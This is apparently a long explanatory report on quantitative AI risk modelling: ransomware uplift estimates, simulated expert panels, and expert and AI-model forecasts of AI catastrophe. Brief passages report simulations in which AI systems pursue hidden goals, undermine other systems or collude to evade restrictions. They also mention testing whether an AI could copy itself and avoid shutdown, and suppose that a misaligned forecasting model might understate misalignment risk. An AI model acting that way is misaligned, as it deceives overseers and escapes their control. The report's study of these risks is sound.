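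For attempts per group, Murray and colleagues made three estimates. A group's working hours suggested 150 a year, the known number of successful attacks suggested 350, and the income needed to keep a group together suggested 400. They settled on 200. Nine attack steps, with probabilities between 50% and 90%, multiply to a 6.4% chance of success. The average damage is about $0.8 million, of which recovery costs make up four-fifths and ransom the rest. The baseline is then:

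10 groups × 200 attempts × 6.4% × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

Each of these inputs is very uncertain. The modellers' 90% range for the number of groups runs from 1 to 40, and for attempts from 75 to 500. Attackers do not publish their failures, and many victims do not disclose attacks. The inputs also partly depend on each other, because the estimates of 350 and 400 attempts were both based on an assumed success rate of about 10%. With the 6.4% that the team calculated later, the same reasoning would give about 550 attempts instead of 350.

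The team compared the model's ransom income with outside figures. Scaled up to all affiliates, it comes to about $600 million a year, while blockchain analysts put worldwide ransom payments at $813 million in 2024. That supports the rough size of the ransom figure, though ransom is only a fifth of the modelled damage. In another test, the team secretly falsified three of twelve probabilities before sending them to an expert reviewer, who objected to all three. This suggests that review can catch gross errors, though the test involved only one reviewer.

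### From a test score to a change in risk

The best evidence of uplift would be counts of real attacks with and without AI, but such data are scarce. Randomised trials with human participants are also informative, but they are expensive, and each tests only one AI system, which developers soon replace. SaferAI's team chose benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) because anyone can run them cheaply on each new system.

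The modellers picked two of more than 20 cybersecurity benchmarks. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, ranked by how long the fastest human team took. BountyBench uses real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. The modellers tied each factor to one of the two, and some of the matches are poor. For example, neither benchmark tests anything like negotiating a ransom, so they tied success at extortion to Cybench, reasoning that its cryptography puzzles might at least indicate how well the attackers could lock the files. In an online discussion of the team's public summary, *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, one of them said the reliance on two benchmarks was probably the main limitation of the approach.

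Experts next estimate the value of a factor in the model, assuming that a particular task is the hardest one the AI system can do. This means that the system solves that task and all easier ones more than nine times in ten, and mostly fails at harder ones. For example, an expert might read the description of a Cybench puzzle and estimate how often a criminal group with full access to such a system would gain control of a victim's network. The experts repeat this for about five tasks of rising difficulty, which gives a curve relating ability to risk. When a new AI system appears, a modeller can run the benchmark and read the new value off the curve without consulting the experts again. This is the method's main practical advantage, and it depends on the benchmark continuing to measure the abilities that matter for the risk.

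For each question, an expert gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two extremes. For the invented example, an expert might answer 2%, 6%, 3% and "80% confident". Experts tend to give ranges that are too narrow when asked directly for a 90% range, and letting them state their own confidence is meant to reduce this. The experts first answer alone, then discuss their reasons in a workshop led by superforecasters, and then answer again in private.

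Real AI systems fail at some easy tasks and solve some hard ones, so their results do not match a single level on a difficulty ranking. The best BountyBench result available to the team came from OpenAI's Codex, which found five of the flaws. These ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 on the team's difficulty ranking of 47 tasks. The team added the ranks to get 113, noted that the numbers from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and treated Codex as able to do the 14 easiest tasks. AI models had produced most of the ranking, and a human expert had checked part of it. An error at this stage shifts every estimate that uses the benchmark.

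### Combining the answers

Suppose the experts' best guesses in the invented example multiply the number of groups by 1.3, attempts by 1.2, the success rate by 1.5 and damage per success by 1.1.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Share of the increase (log scale) | Yearly damage avoided if this factor alone returned to its old value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 200 | 260 | 28% | $11.9 million |
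| Attempts per group per year | 5 | 6 | 19% | $8.6 million |
| Chance of success | 2% | 3% | 43% | $17.2 million |
| Damage per success | $1 million | $1.1 million | 10% | $4.7 million |
| **Total damage per year** | **$20 million** | **about $51 million** | **100%** | |

No factor rises by more than half, but total damage rises to 2.6 times its old level because the increases multiply.

Each factor's contribution is harder to calculate because it depends on the order in which the factors change. The rise in the success rate would add $10 million in damage on its own, but $17.2 million if the other three factors had already risen. Logarithms avoid this problem because they turn multiplication into addition. The success rate rises by a factor of 1.5, which has a natural logarithm of 0.405. The logarithms for all four factors add up to 0.945, so the success rate's share is 43%. SaferAI's team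 reach the same shares through Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages a factor's contribution over every possible order.

The shares are useful for comparing scenarios of different sizes. A regulator deciding on a safeguard needs the last column, which gives the damage that reversing each increase would prevent. Those savings add up to more than the $31 million increase because each includes the factor's interaction with the others. It would therefore be a mistake to add the benefits of several safeguards when each was calculated as if it were the only one.

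So far the example uses only best guesses. To include the experts' uncertainty, modellers fit a probability distribution to each four-part answer and run a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws from those distributions perhaps 100,000 times and calculates a total each time. Suppose each of the four figures with AI has a 90% chance of being correct to within a factor of two, and the errors are unrelated. Half of the simulated totals would then fall below $51 million, and 90% would fall between about $13 million and $206 million. The average would be about $73 million, because doubling a figure adds more to the total than halving it removes.

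Murray and colleagues take all the values in each draw from the same expert. This keeps a pessimist's answers together, and the final spread includes both the disagreement between experts and each expert's own uncertainty.

The resulting range describes uncertainty about average yearly damage and leaves out chance variation from year to year. This variation hardly matters for the hypothetical ransomware groups, because they carry out about 47 successful attacks a year and chance would seldom change the total damage by more than a third. It matters much more for rare disasters, which cause no damage in most years. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that officials may prefer to know the probability that damage exceeds a given amount. They suggest modelling extreme losses separately, because experts find it hard to account for them when estimating averages.

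### What the nine cyber models found

SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Each scenario required about 50 four-part answers from every expert, so the nine covered only one, ransomware against small firms. For the other scenarios, the team prompted Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer in turn as five specialists, such as a malware analyst and a former intelligence officer, and had one human expert look for implausible answers.

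With the best AI systems of the time, estimated damage was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. Amateur phishing showed the largest relative increase. No single factor drove the increases across the scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the most important. The simulated experts reasoned that more attacks would bring more attention from the police. Estimated damage was even higher for a hypothetical AI system that could do every task in the benchmarks.

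"Seven of nine" is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the team selected scenarios in which they expected AI to help attackers. The proportion therefore can't be generalised to all cyberattacks, and it mostly reflects the judgement of one AI model.

The two exceptions were espionage by leading states and ransomware against large firms, where estimated damage fell below the baseline. The simulated experts argued that the AI tools of 2025 would slow down or mislead such skilled attackers. They lowered several factors slightly, and these decreases multiplied into a large one. Murray and colleagues also found a statistical cause. Suppose the baseline for some quantity is most likely 200 but could be anywhere from 100 to 900. Their formula for the average, (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6, gives 300. If the simulated panel then keeps 200 as the most likely value but narrows the range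 to between 150 and 250, the average drops to 200. Estimated risk falls by a third even though the panel sees no change. A regulator should not conclude from these two results that AI makes state espionage less dangerous.

For ransomware against small firms, the simulated panel's answers produced a most likely figure of about $103 million a year with 2025 systems (90% range: $9 million to $1.7 billion). For a system that could do all the benchmark tasks, the most likely figure was $196 million (90% range: $30 million to $2.9 billion). Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures for now, but they think the models can already help with relative questions, such as which attack steps defenders should work on first. That is reasonable when the same errors affect both sides of a comparison, but the espionage result shows that they do not always.

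The figures are also old for this field. The team ran the simulations in October 2025, using test results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's o3. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks the length of the cybersecurity tasks that leading AI systems can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long the tasks take a human. In February 2026 it estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, and AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have since done much better than the trend. Even at the estimated rate, the length would have grown about eightfold between October 2025 and December 2026. The estimates for a system that can do every benchmark task are therefore probably a better guide to present AI than those labelled "state of the art", although no such system existed when the experts made the estimates.

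The models make two simplifying assumptions that raise the estimates: that attackers get past all of an AI developer's safeguards, and that defenders do not use AI to improve their methods. The team defend the first by pointing to reports that determined users can still get around safeguards, and the second by arguing that attackers are likely to adopt AI faster than defenders. Both assumptions could become wrong quite quickly, and a regulator considering a rule on safeguards would need a model that includes the effect of safeguards.

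### Can AI systems stand in for the experts?

Eight of the nine models depend on the simulated panel, so it matters how closely its answers match those of people. In the ransomware scenario, which allows a direct comparison, the simulated experts' probability estimates differed from the human average by no more than 6% on average and 15% at most. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of groups or the cost of recovery, were up to 70% lower than the human average.

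Such differences compound because the estimates are multiplied together. If a simulated panel's estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage were each half the human figure, its total would be one-eighth as large. In the team's results, the human estimate of the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times the simulated panel's. Murray and colleagues conclude that their other eight models may understate the risk.

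The human experts also disagreed with one another about quantities. Some expected AI to bring in many new ransomware groups. Others replied that technical skill was not the main obstacle, since an affiliate needs a reputation and sometimes money. The operator LockBit, for example, had asked newcomers for a deposit of one bitcoin. A benchmark score does little to settle that disagreement. Experts can also differ more widely about the number of attackers than about a probability, because a probability cannot exceed 100% and the number of attackers has no such limit.

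Both panels made mistakes. The simulated experts sometimes predicted less harm from a more capable AI system, although the question specified that it could do everything the weaker one could. One human expert gave a figure one-third of the baseline, apparently because they had overlooked it, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability. The human panel had only nine people, so one such answer can noticeably change the result.

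*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) repeated the ransomware study with simulated panels running on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. Fritz also co-authored SaferAI's cyber report. The simulated panels agreed with the humans on most quantities. The largest gaps were again in open-ended counts and, in a separate study of melting ice sheets, in forecasts for the distant future. Lorenz and Fritz traced one persistent gap in the ransomware study to an ambiguous question, and the answers were consistent after they clarified it. Some of the disagreement in SaferAI's results may therefore come from the wording of the questions rather than from different views about AI.

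Agreement with nine people does not show that either panel is right, so Lorenz and Fritz also tested their panels on quantities with known answers. They hid one AI agent's score on a cybersecurity benchmark and asked the panel to predict it from the scores and descriptions of the other agents. The two leading models were off by about 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 for guessing the mean. When the researchers removed the names of the agents and benchmarks, the predictions became nearly useless, so the panels were drawing on knowledge of which agents are stronger. These results are only modest evidence that the panels can predict what criminals will do, which is much harder than predicting a test score from similar scores.

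The panels' ranges were less reliable than their central estimates. Depending on the benchmark, the ranges contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, and Lorenz and Fritz warn against reading them as calibrated confidence intervals. SaferAI's simulated panel was also more certain than its human one, especially about very capable AI. An official who receives estimates from a simulated panel should assume that the real uncertainty is larger than stated.

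The main argument for simulated panels is that they save time. A three-round study with human experts usually takes three to four months, by which time developers may have released a new AI system. Researchers can rerun a simulated panel whenever the evidence changes. Human panels are also limited because few people know both AI development and the field in which the harm would occur, as participants pointed out at a workshop on AI risk modelling that Jackson and colleagues report on. A sensible compromise would be to use simulated panels for initial estimates of hundreds of inputs, and human experts for the quantities that change the total most.

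### Would it be better to ask for the total?

One commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment* raised a more basic objection, arguing that experts would usually be more accurate if they skipped the steps and estimated total damage directly. If attacks become very profitable, many more people will attempt them, and if losses mount, companies will spend more on defence and governments may intervene. An expert estimating the total can allow for these changes, which a model that multiplies fixed factors cannot do. The commenter accepted that modelling contributes more to risk estimates in nuclear safety.

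The team agreed that the biggest drawback of their models was probably that they are static. They said that experts find narrow questions easier, and cited older research in which breaking a question down improved the estimates. They also feared that experts asked for a total would each imagine a different situation, so nobody could tell whether the experts disagreed about the facts or had understood the question differently.

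The commenter did not accept that easier agreement is an advantage. If experts agree on every narrow question but not on the total risk, they must disagree about how the parts combine, and the modeller settles that dispute by choosing the formula. This seems right, so a narrow range from a detailed model can reflect the modeller's choices more than the experts' confidence.

Nobody has yet tested the two approaches against each other for AI risk. The team said they would like to use both and look for faults in the model where the results differ, but they lacked the time and the money to pay more experts. A direct estimate may be better for a regulator who wants to know how much damage to expect, but it gives little help in choosing a safeguard, because it does not show which part of the attack the safeguard would have to change.

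### Networks, bands and insurance prices

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) recommends turning scattered evidence into figures with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of uncertain events in which each event's probability depends on the events that influence it. SaferAI's modellers use a simplified version that only calculates forwards, from AI ability to damage. With a fuller network, modellers can also work backwards from what people observe.

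Suppose analysts think there is a 30% chance that phishing gangs have learned to use AI well. The gangs' campaigns succeed 6% of the time if they have and 2% if they have not, so the expected success rate is 3.2%. Then companies report a surge in well-written, personalised scam emails. The analysts believe such a surge would be 80% likely if the gangs had learned to use AI well and 20% likely if they had not. Bayes' rule then raises the 30% to 63% and the expected success rate to 4.5%. A regulator could update the estimate this way each month as incident reports arrive.

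Jackson, Raman and colleagues illustrate the approach with AI-aided phishing and do not propose a definite limit. The main drawback is the number of inputs. An event that depends on five yes-or-no conditions requires 32 probabilities, one for each combination, and no data exist for most of them.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto et al., 2025) requires less detail. According to Murray and colleagues, assessors using this method place likelihood in broad bands that span orders of magnitude and combine it with severity, from marginal to globally catastrophic, on a ten-level scale. They find the likelihood by multiplying three probabilities: that a dangerous capability exists, that someone misuses it if it exists, and that harm follows if they do.

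If the three probabilities were 50%, 10% and 1%, multiplying them would give 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000. If the model reports this as a band from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, the last probability could be anywhere from 0.2% to 2% without changing the band. Bands therefore avoid implying more precision than a guess has, and they let a small team cover many dangers quickly. But a safeguard that halves the risk may leave it in the same band, so bands are better for deciding which risks to study than for comparing the benefits of safeguards.

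All these approaches start from scenarios that somebody has already thought of. *Dark Speculation* (2025), by the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and co-authors, focuses on this problem. It proposes that one group write detailed stories of possible AI catastrophes and that insurance underwriters separately estimate the probability and cost of each. Officials would then combine the results. The two groups would work separately because people who have invented a vivid disaster may be poor judges of how likely it is.

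Suppose the underwriters receive three stories. They give the first a yearly chance of 1 in 100 and a loss of $5 billion, the second 1 in 500 and $50 billion, and the third 1 in 2,000 and $1 trillion. The expected losses are $50 million, $100 million and $500 million a year, or $650 million in total. More than three-quarters of that comes from the least likely story, whose probability is also the hardest to judge. The total also grows with each new story, so the officials would have to check that no two stories describe the same event.

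In August 2026 Carpenter followed this with a proposal modelled on terrorism insurance, which faces a similar problem. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many American insurers stopped covering terrorism because they could not price it. Congress agreed in 2002 that the government would share the largest losses, and modelling firms began to estimate the cost of thousands of imagined attacks. This shows that an industry can work with prices for events that have no useful record, but large attacks have been too rare to test whether the prices are accurate. Underwriters who sell real policies at least lose money if they set prices too low, a check that is missing from an exercise in which no policies are sold.

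### Which risks have a model?

The most developed models cover cyberattacks. They include SaferAI's nine models, the Berkeley group's work on phishing, and *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, from the research institute GovAI. The GovAI paper models how AI might help people build self-spreading, data-destroying programs like WannaCry and NotPetya, which caused worldwide damage in 2017. GovAI notes that few published models explain how AI's cyber abilities would lead to harm. Even together, the models described here do not give a figure for total cyber risk, because SaferAI's team had to define each scenario narrowly to make it possible to estimate, and would need many more to cover the field.

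Righetti's model for biological weapons covers an epidemic started by a lone attacker. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) considers how to apply SaferAI's method to biology, and identifies the lack of past attacks as the main difference from cybersecurity. Cybersecurity experts can check their estimates against decades of incident records, but in biology the estimates of uplift would come almost entirely from the expert panel. The panel would need specialists in biological weapons programmes, biodefence, and laboratory safety and security.

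SaferAI's team believe their method would also work for harmful manipulation, but they have tested it in depth only on cyberattacks. They don't claim it works for bias or job losses, where harm builds up gradually from many causes rather than through a sequence of steps.

Loss of control has no comparable model, and people do not agree on what the term covers. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) compares two official definitions. The EU's code of practice describes it as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report, a review by an international panel of experts, defines it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. A brief failure to shut down one system could meet the first definition but not the second, so the probability of loss of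 control would be much higher under the first.

The method also fits loss of control badly. It multiplies a baseline by an uplift, but the risk of losing control of AI is zero without AI, so the result would always be zero. The sequence of steps would also depend on what the AI system tends to do, which a test of its abilities does not measure. Murray and colleagues listed loss of control among the risks their method should suit, but noted that it has no baseline in the usual sense. In the later online discussion, a member of the team said they were pursuing "a very different approach that is more qualitative in nature".

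Some researchers are trying to measure warning signs instead. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) scores AI systems on behaviour that might precede a loss of control, and tests whether the score predicts failures in contained simulations. In these simulations, AI systems may pursue hidden goals, undermine other systems or work together to get around restrictions. A regulator could use such a score to decide which of two systems to examine first. To turn it into a risk estimate, someone would still have to work out how often the same failures would happen outside the simulation, and how much harm they would do.

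## How likely do experts and forecasters think an AI catastrophe is?

Because no detailed risk model covers loss of control, regulators who want a figure for the worst outcomes have to rely on forecasts based on judgement. Journalists now report such figures as "P(doom)", the probability of doom. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quotes Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI could kill all humans above 10%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which could mean much less than extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), however, presents his figure as the chance of human extinction within a few decades.

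Researchers have tried to replace such remarks with surveys that ask many people the same question about a defined event and period. The results still range from far below 1% to more than 20%, partly because the surveys define catastrophe very differently.

### The 2022 tournament and its follow-up

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting methods, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. In a summary written with the Institute, Hadshar reports that 169 people took part. About half were superforecasters and the rest were experts, including about thirty AI specialists. Participants forecast and debated in four stages, with incentives to be accurate and to persuade others.

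The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38%. The relative gap was larger for extinction by 2030, with the experts' median of 0.02% being 200 times the superforecasters' 0.0001%.

The tournament also asked about a less extreme event, in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. AI experts gave this a 12% chance of happening by 2100, and superforecasters gave it about 2%. The Institute still uses nearly the same definition, so these figures are easier to compare with recent ones.

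In 2023 the Institute studied why people disagree so much. It recruited 11 AI experts who were concerned about the technology and 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, who spent weeks reading and debating each other's arguments. Both groups estimated the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The concerned group's median began at 25% and the sceptics' at 0.1%, a 250-fold gap that Lohn cites as a sign of how little agreement there is. By the end the medians were 20% and 0.12%, still a gap of about 170-fold.

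Participants also looked for questions with answers that would be known by 2030 and could change their minds. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers calculated that the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups' forecasts on average. When asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of bad outcomes, including very low human well-being, the sceptics put the probability at 30% and the concerned group at 40%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon AI could do such damage.

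### The expert panel in 2026

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a standing survey that the Institute now runs. The panel, called LEAP, has 339 experts from industry, academia and policy, who answer new questions about once a month. Superforecasters and members of the public answer many of the same questions.

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, LEAP asked about catastrophes. The event was again AI directly causing the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, which would now mean more than 800 million people. The median expert gave this a 0.3% chance of happening by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100.

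The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) also gives the experts' median answers under two assumptions about AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
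| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The Institute says rapid progress raises the risk about fivefold. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase is more than twelvefold for 2030, which is closer to the period a regulator plans for.

Optimistic and pessimistic experts on the panel agreed that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about what would happen after the first serious accidents. Some expected those accidents to prompt protective rules long before AI could kill a tenth of humanity.

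All three groups thought smaller disasters were much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. Superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%. The experts thought there was a one in four chance that such an event, if it happens at all, would come by 2031, which implies a probability of roughly 16% by that year. They most often expected such an event to come from a cyberattack or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

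LEAP also includes forecasts of cybercrime losses, which regulators will be able to check years before anyone can judge the panel's forecasts of a catastrophe. In 2025, Americans told the FBI they had lost nearly $21 billion to cyber-enabled crime. The median expert predicted that reported losses would be $25 billion in 2026 if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. For 2031, the predictions were $46 billion and $70 billion.

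### The MIT survey

A survey by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland produced much higher figures. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues questioned 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. Between rounds, the experts saw one another's anonymous answers and reasons and could revise their own.

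The survey covered 24 types of risk, from disinformation to AI-enabled weapons. The experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm for each type they knew about, to show how likely they thought each level was by late 2030. For 18 of the 24 types, their average estimate of the chance of catastrophic harm was at least 10% if nobody introduced new safeguards. The highest averages were 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks.

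In this survey, "catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or a comparable harm that is hard to count. The severity table from MIT FutureTech, the research group involved, includes global democratic collapse. At about $8 million a death, the value used in Righetti's estimate of epidemic damage, $100 billion corresponds to 12,500 deaths, so the financial threshold is about 80 times lower than the one for deaths. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported a one-in-five chance of dangerous weapons capabilities or of mass harm that could kill millions, although the experts' answers also covered losses in which nobody dies.

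Policymakers also cannot add the figures for different risks together. If 18 catastrophes each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one would be 85% if they were independent, but only 10% if the same event would set off all of them. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for this combined probability, and they expect the catastrophes to be correlated.

The survey's public summary, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, argues that most frameworks for managing risk would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. That is about 2% a year, roughly a hundred times the British Health and Safety Executive's guideline of one in 5,000 a year for an accident that kills 50 or more people. But that guideline concerns deaths, and the survey does not show how much of the 10% involves deaths. The argument is strong if the experts mainly had deaths in mind, but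 much weaker if they were thinking of financial losses.

The experts also answered for a world in which governments and companies make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. In that scenario, the figures for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks fell to 12% each. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of this world short and acknowledge that the experts may have imagined different policies, so a regulator cannot credit the reduction to any particular measure.

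### Conditional forecasts of biological risk

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study of biological risk is more useful in this respect because it named the safeguards. The median expert put the chance of a large human-caused epidemic in 2028 at 0.3%, rising to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza, and falling back to 0.4% with safeguards. The institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a short memo on the study, describes them. (An LLM is a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots.) Developers would keep their most advanced models private and protect them against misuse, and major economies would require suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. On these figures, the measures would remove nearly nine-tenths of the added risk. Since each epidemic would kill at least 100,000 people, the reduction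 of 0.85 percentage points would prevent at least 850 expected deaths a year. If each death prevented is valued at $8 million, the benefit is about $6.8 billion a year, which an official could compare with the cost of the safeguards.

The experts put the risk at 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, years earlier than most participants expected. But when Parry and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters after that result, the median estimate was only 0.3%, although the question covered a slightly broader event. The two surveys had different participants, which may explain part of the difference. People may also take a test less seriously once AI has passed it, or the first group may have assumed that AI good enough to pass would be dangerous in other ways too. Whatever the reason, a regulator should not treat a conditional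 forecast as the current risk just because the condition has been met.

The same forecasters then overestimated how much AI would help in practice. Before the laboratory trial with novices ended, Parry and colleagues asked them to predict its results. The median forecast was that 27% of novices with AI would complete the core tasks, against 12% of those with only the internet. The actual figures were 5.2% with AI and 6.6% without. Virologists did worst, forecasting 40% with AI and 30% without, while superforecasters predicted 16% and 8%. Of the 65 people who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak, nine raised it and 30 left it unchanged. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

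Forecasters thus expected AI to reach a test score later than it did, and expected it to provide practical help too early. They still thought practical help mattered, and their median estimate of the risk would be 1.3% if half of the novices with AI succeeded in a future trial. But they expected only 11% of them to succeed in 2030.

### How good are AI models at forecasting?

AI systems can now answer such questions at far lower cost than a panel of experts. The Forecasting Research Institute tests them on ForecastBench, a set of questions about events whose outcomes will soon be known. Some questions are about published data, such as share prices or counts of armed conflicts. Others come from prediction markets and similar sites, and often require judgement about one-off events.

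AI systems' forecasting accuracy has improved quickly. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened, so lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Superforecasters scored 0.081. By July 2026, several AI systems had matched the superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. A system from Cassi AI ranked slightly above the superforecasters' median on market questions, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

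The Institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to estimate statistically how they would have done on newer questions, which it acknowledges is a weakness of the comparison. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to calling the result parity, because the AI systems keep improving while the human baseline stays fixed. Good Judgment has an interest in the result because it sells superforecasters' services, but the objection is sound. The Institute planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

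A more important criticism for forecasts of catastrophe is that ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price on market questions, so a system can score well by staying close to what a crowd already thinks. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of 527 human and AI forecasters had reliably beaten that price by August 2026. Forecasters have no comparable price to start from when estimating the chance that AI will kill a tenth of humanity by 2050.

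AI models that do well on ordinary questions may also do worse on the questions regulators ask. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts Alexander spoke to believed the models were still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions.

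Questions about cause and effect are harder still. Suppose governments are most likely to require DNA screening after a narrowly avoided attack. A forecast of the risk "if screening becomes law" might then be high even if screening reduces the risk, because the law would be a sign of danger. Researchers at the Institute are studying this problem with Freeciv, a computer strategy game. They can load a saved game, change one thing and play on many times to measure the true effect of the change, then check the AI's forecast against it.

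Both human and AI forecasters have predicted AI progress poorly. Alexander says that in the summer of 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, which it did within months. One surprise proves little, since events with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty. But Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters, the public and, to a lesser extent, AI experts consistently underestimated progress.

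### Asking AI how dangerous AI is

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, a dashboard on which AI models forecast catastrophes. It began with four models: GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. Every week, each model searches the web, reads sources and submits probabilities with a short rationale. The dashboard shows the median of their forecasts.

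On 10 September the models' median forecast for the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe, again defined as the death of at least 10% of humanity, was 0.01% within 12 months, 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The figures for 2050 and 2100 are two to three times those of LEAP's experts. Forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% for Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Forecasts for 2030 rose by a median factor of 1.42 under the assumption that AI capabilities would advance faster over the next six months than each model had forecast.

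The models behind these forecasts learned from text that includes many human estimates of AI risk, and they can find more online, including the results of LEAP and the 2022 tournament. Agreement between AIRO and a human panel is therefore weak evidence that either is right. The four models are also not independent of one another, since they come from two companies whose training may affect how a model answers questions about the dangers of AI. Training could raise or lower the models' estimates, and nobody can measure the error by comparing those estimates with past catastrophes.

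The AI models that forecast on AIRO also have an unusual conflict of interest, because some of their forecasts concern misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend. A misaligned model might have reason to understate that danger, so a low figure is least reassuring when the danger is real. There is no evidence that the models on AIRO have done this, and outsiders can check their published reasons and sources.

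AIRO's main advantage is that it can repeat the same questions every week, which a panel of people would not tolerate for long. But a change in its median forecast may come from a change in the models used instead of a change in the world. Suppose four models give 1.5%, 5%, 7% and 7.5%, for a median of 6%. If a newer model that gives 7.5% replaces the one that gives 1.5%, the median rises to 7.25%, although the other three forecasts are the same. Such replacements will be frequent because AIRO uses the most capable models available. Officials who follow the dashboard should check each model's forecast before interpreting the trend.

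### Why do the estimates differ so much?

The table below gives the chance of each event by the stated year. The figures are medians, except those from the MIT survey, which are means.

| Exercise | Who answered | Event caused by AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament, 2022 | AI experts | Human extinction | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Tournament, 2022 | Superforecasters | Human extinction | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
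| Tournament, 2022 | AI experts | Over 10% of people die | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Tournament, 2022 | Superforecasters | Over 10% of people die | 0.01% | 0.7% | 2% |
| Follow-up, 2023 | Concerned group | Extinction or permanent collapse | – | – | 20% |
| Follow-up, 2023 | Sceptics | Extinction or permanent collapse | – | – | 0.12% |
| MIT survey, 2025 | Experts on each risk | Over 1 million deaths, $100 billion in losses or similar | up to 21.5% for one type of risk | – | – |
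| LEAP, 2026 | AI experts | Over 10% of people die | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| AIRO, 2026 | Four AI models | At least 10% of people die | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

Definitions explain a large part of the spread. The best evidence is from LEAP, where the same panel put the chance of an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 at 62%, and the chance of one that kills a tenth of humanity by the same year at 2%. The highest MIT figure for 2030 is about 70 times LEAP's, but an event could meet the MIT definition with less than 1/800 as many deaths as LEAP's requires, or with none. Means also tend to be higher than medians when a few people give very high answers. If nine experts say 1% and a tenth says 91%, the median is 1% and the mean is 10%.

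The wording of a question can change people's estimates even when the event stays the same. In the 2022 tournament, members of the public gave a median of 5% for human extinction from any cause by 2100 when they answered in percentages. When they answered in odds and saw examples of very rare events, the median was one in 30 million.

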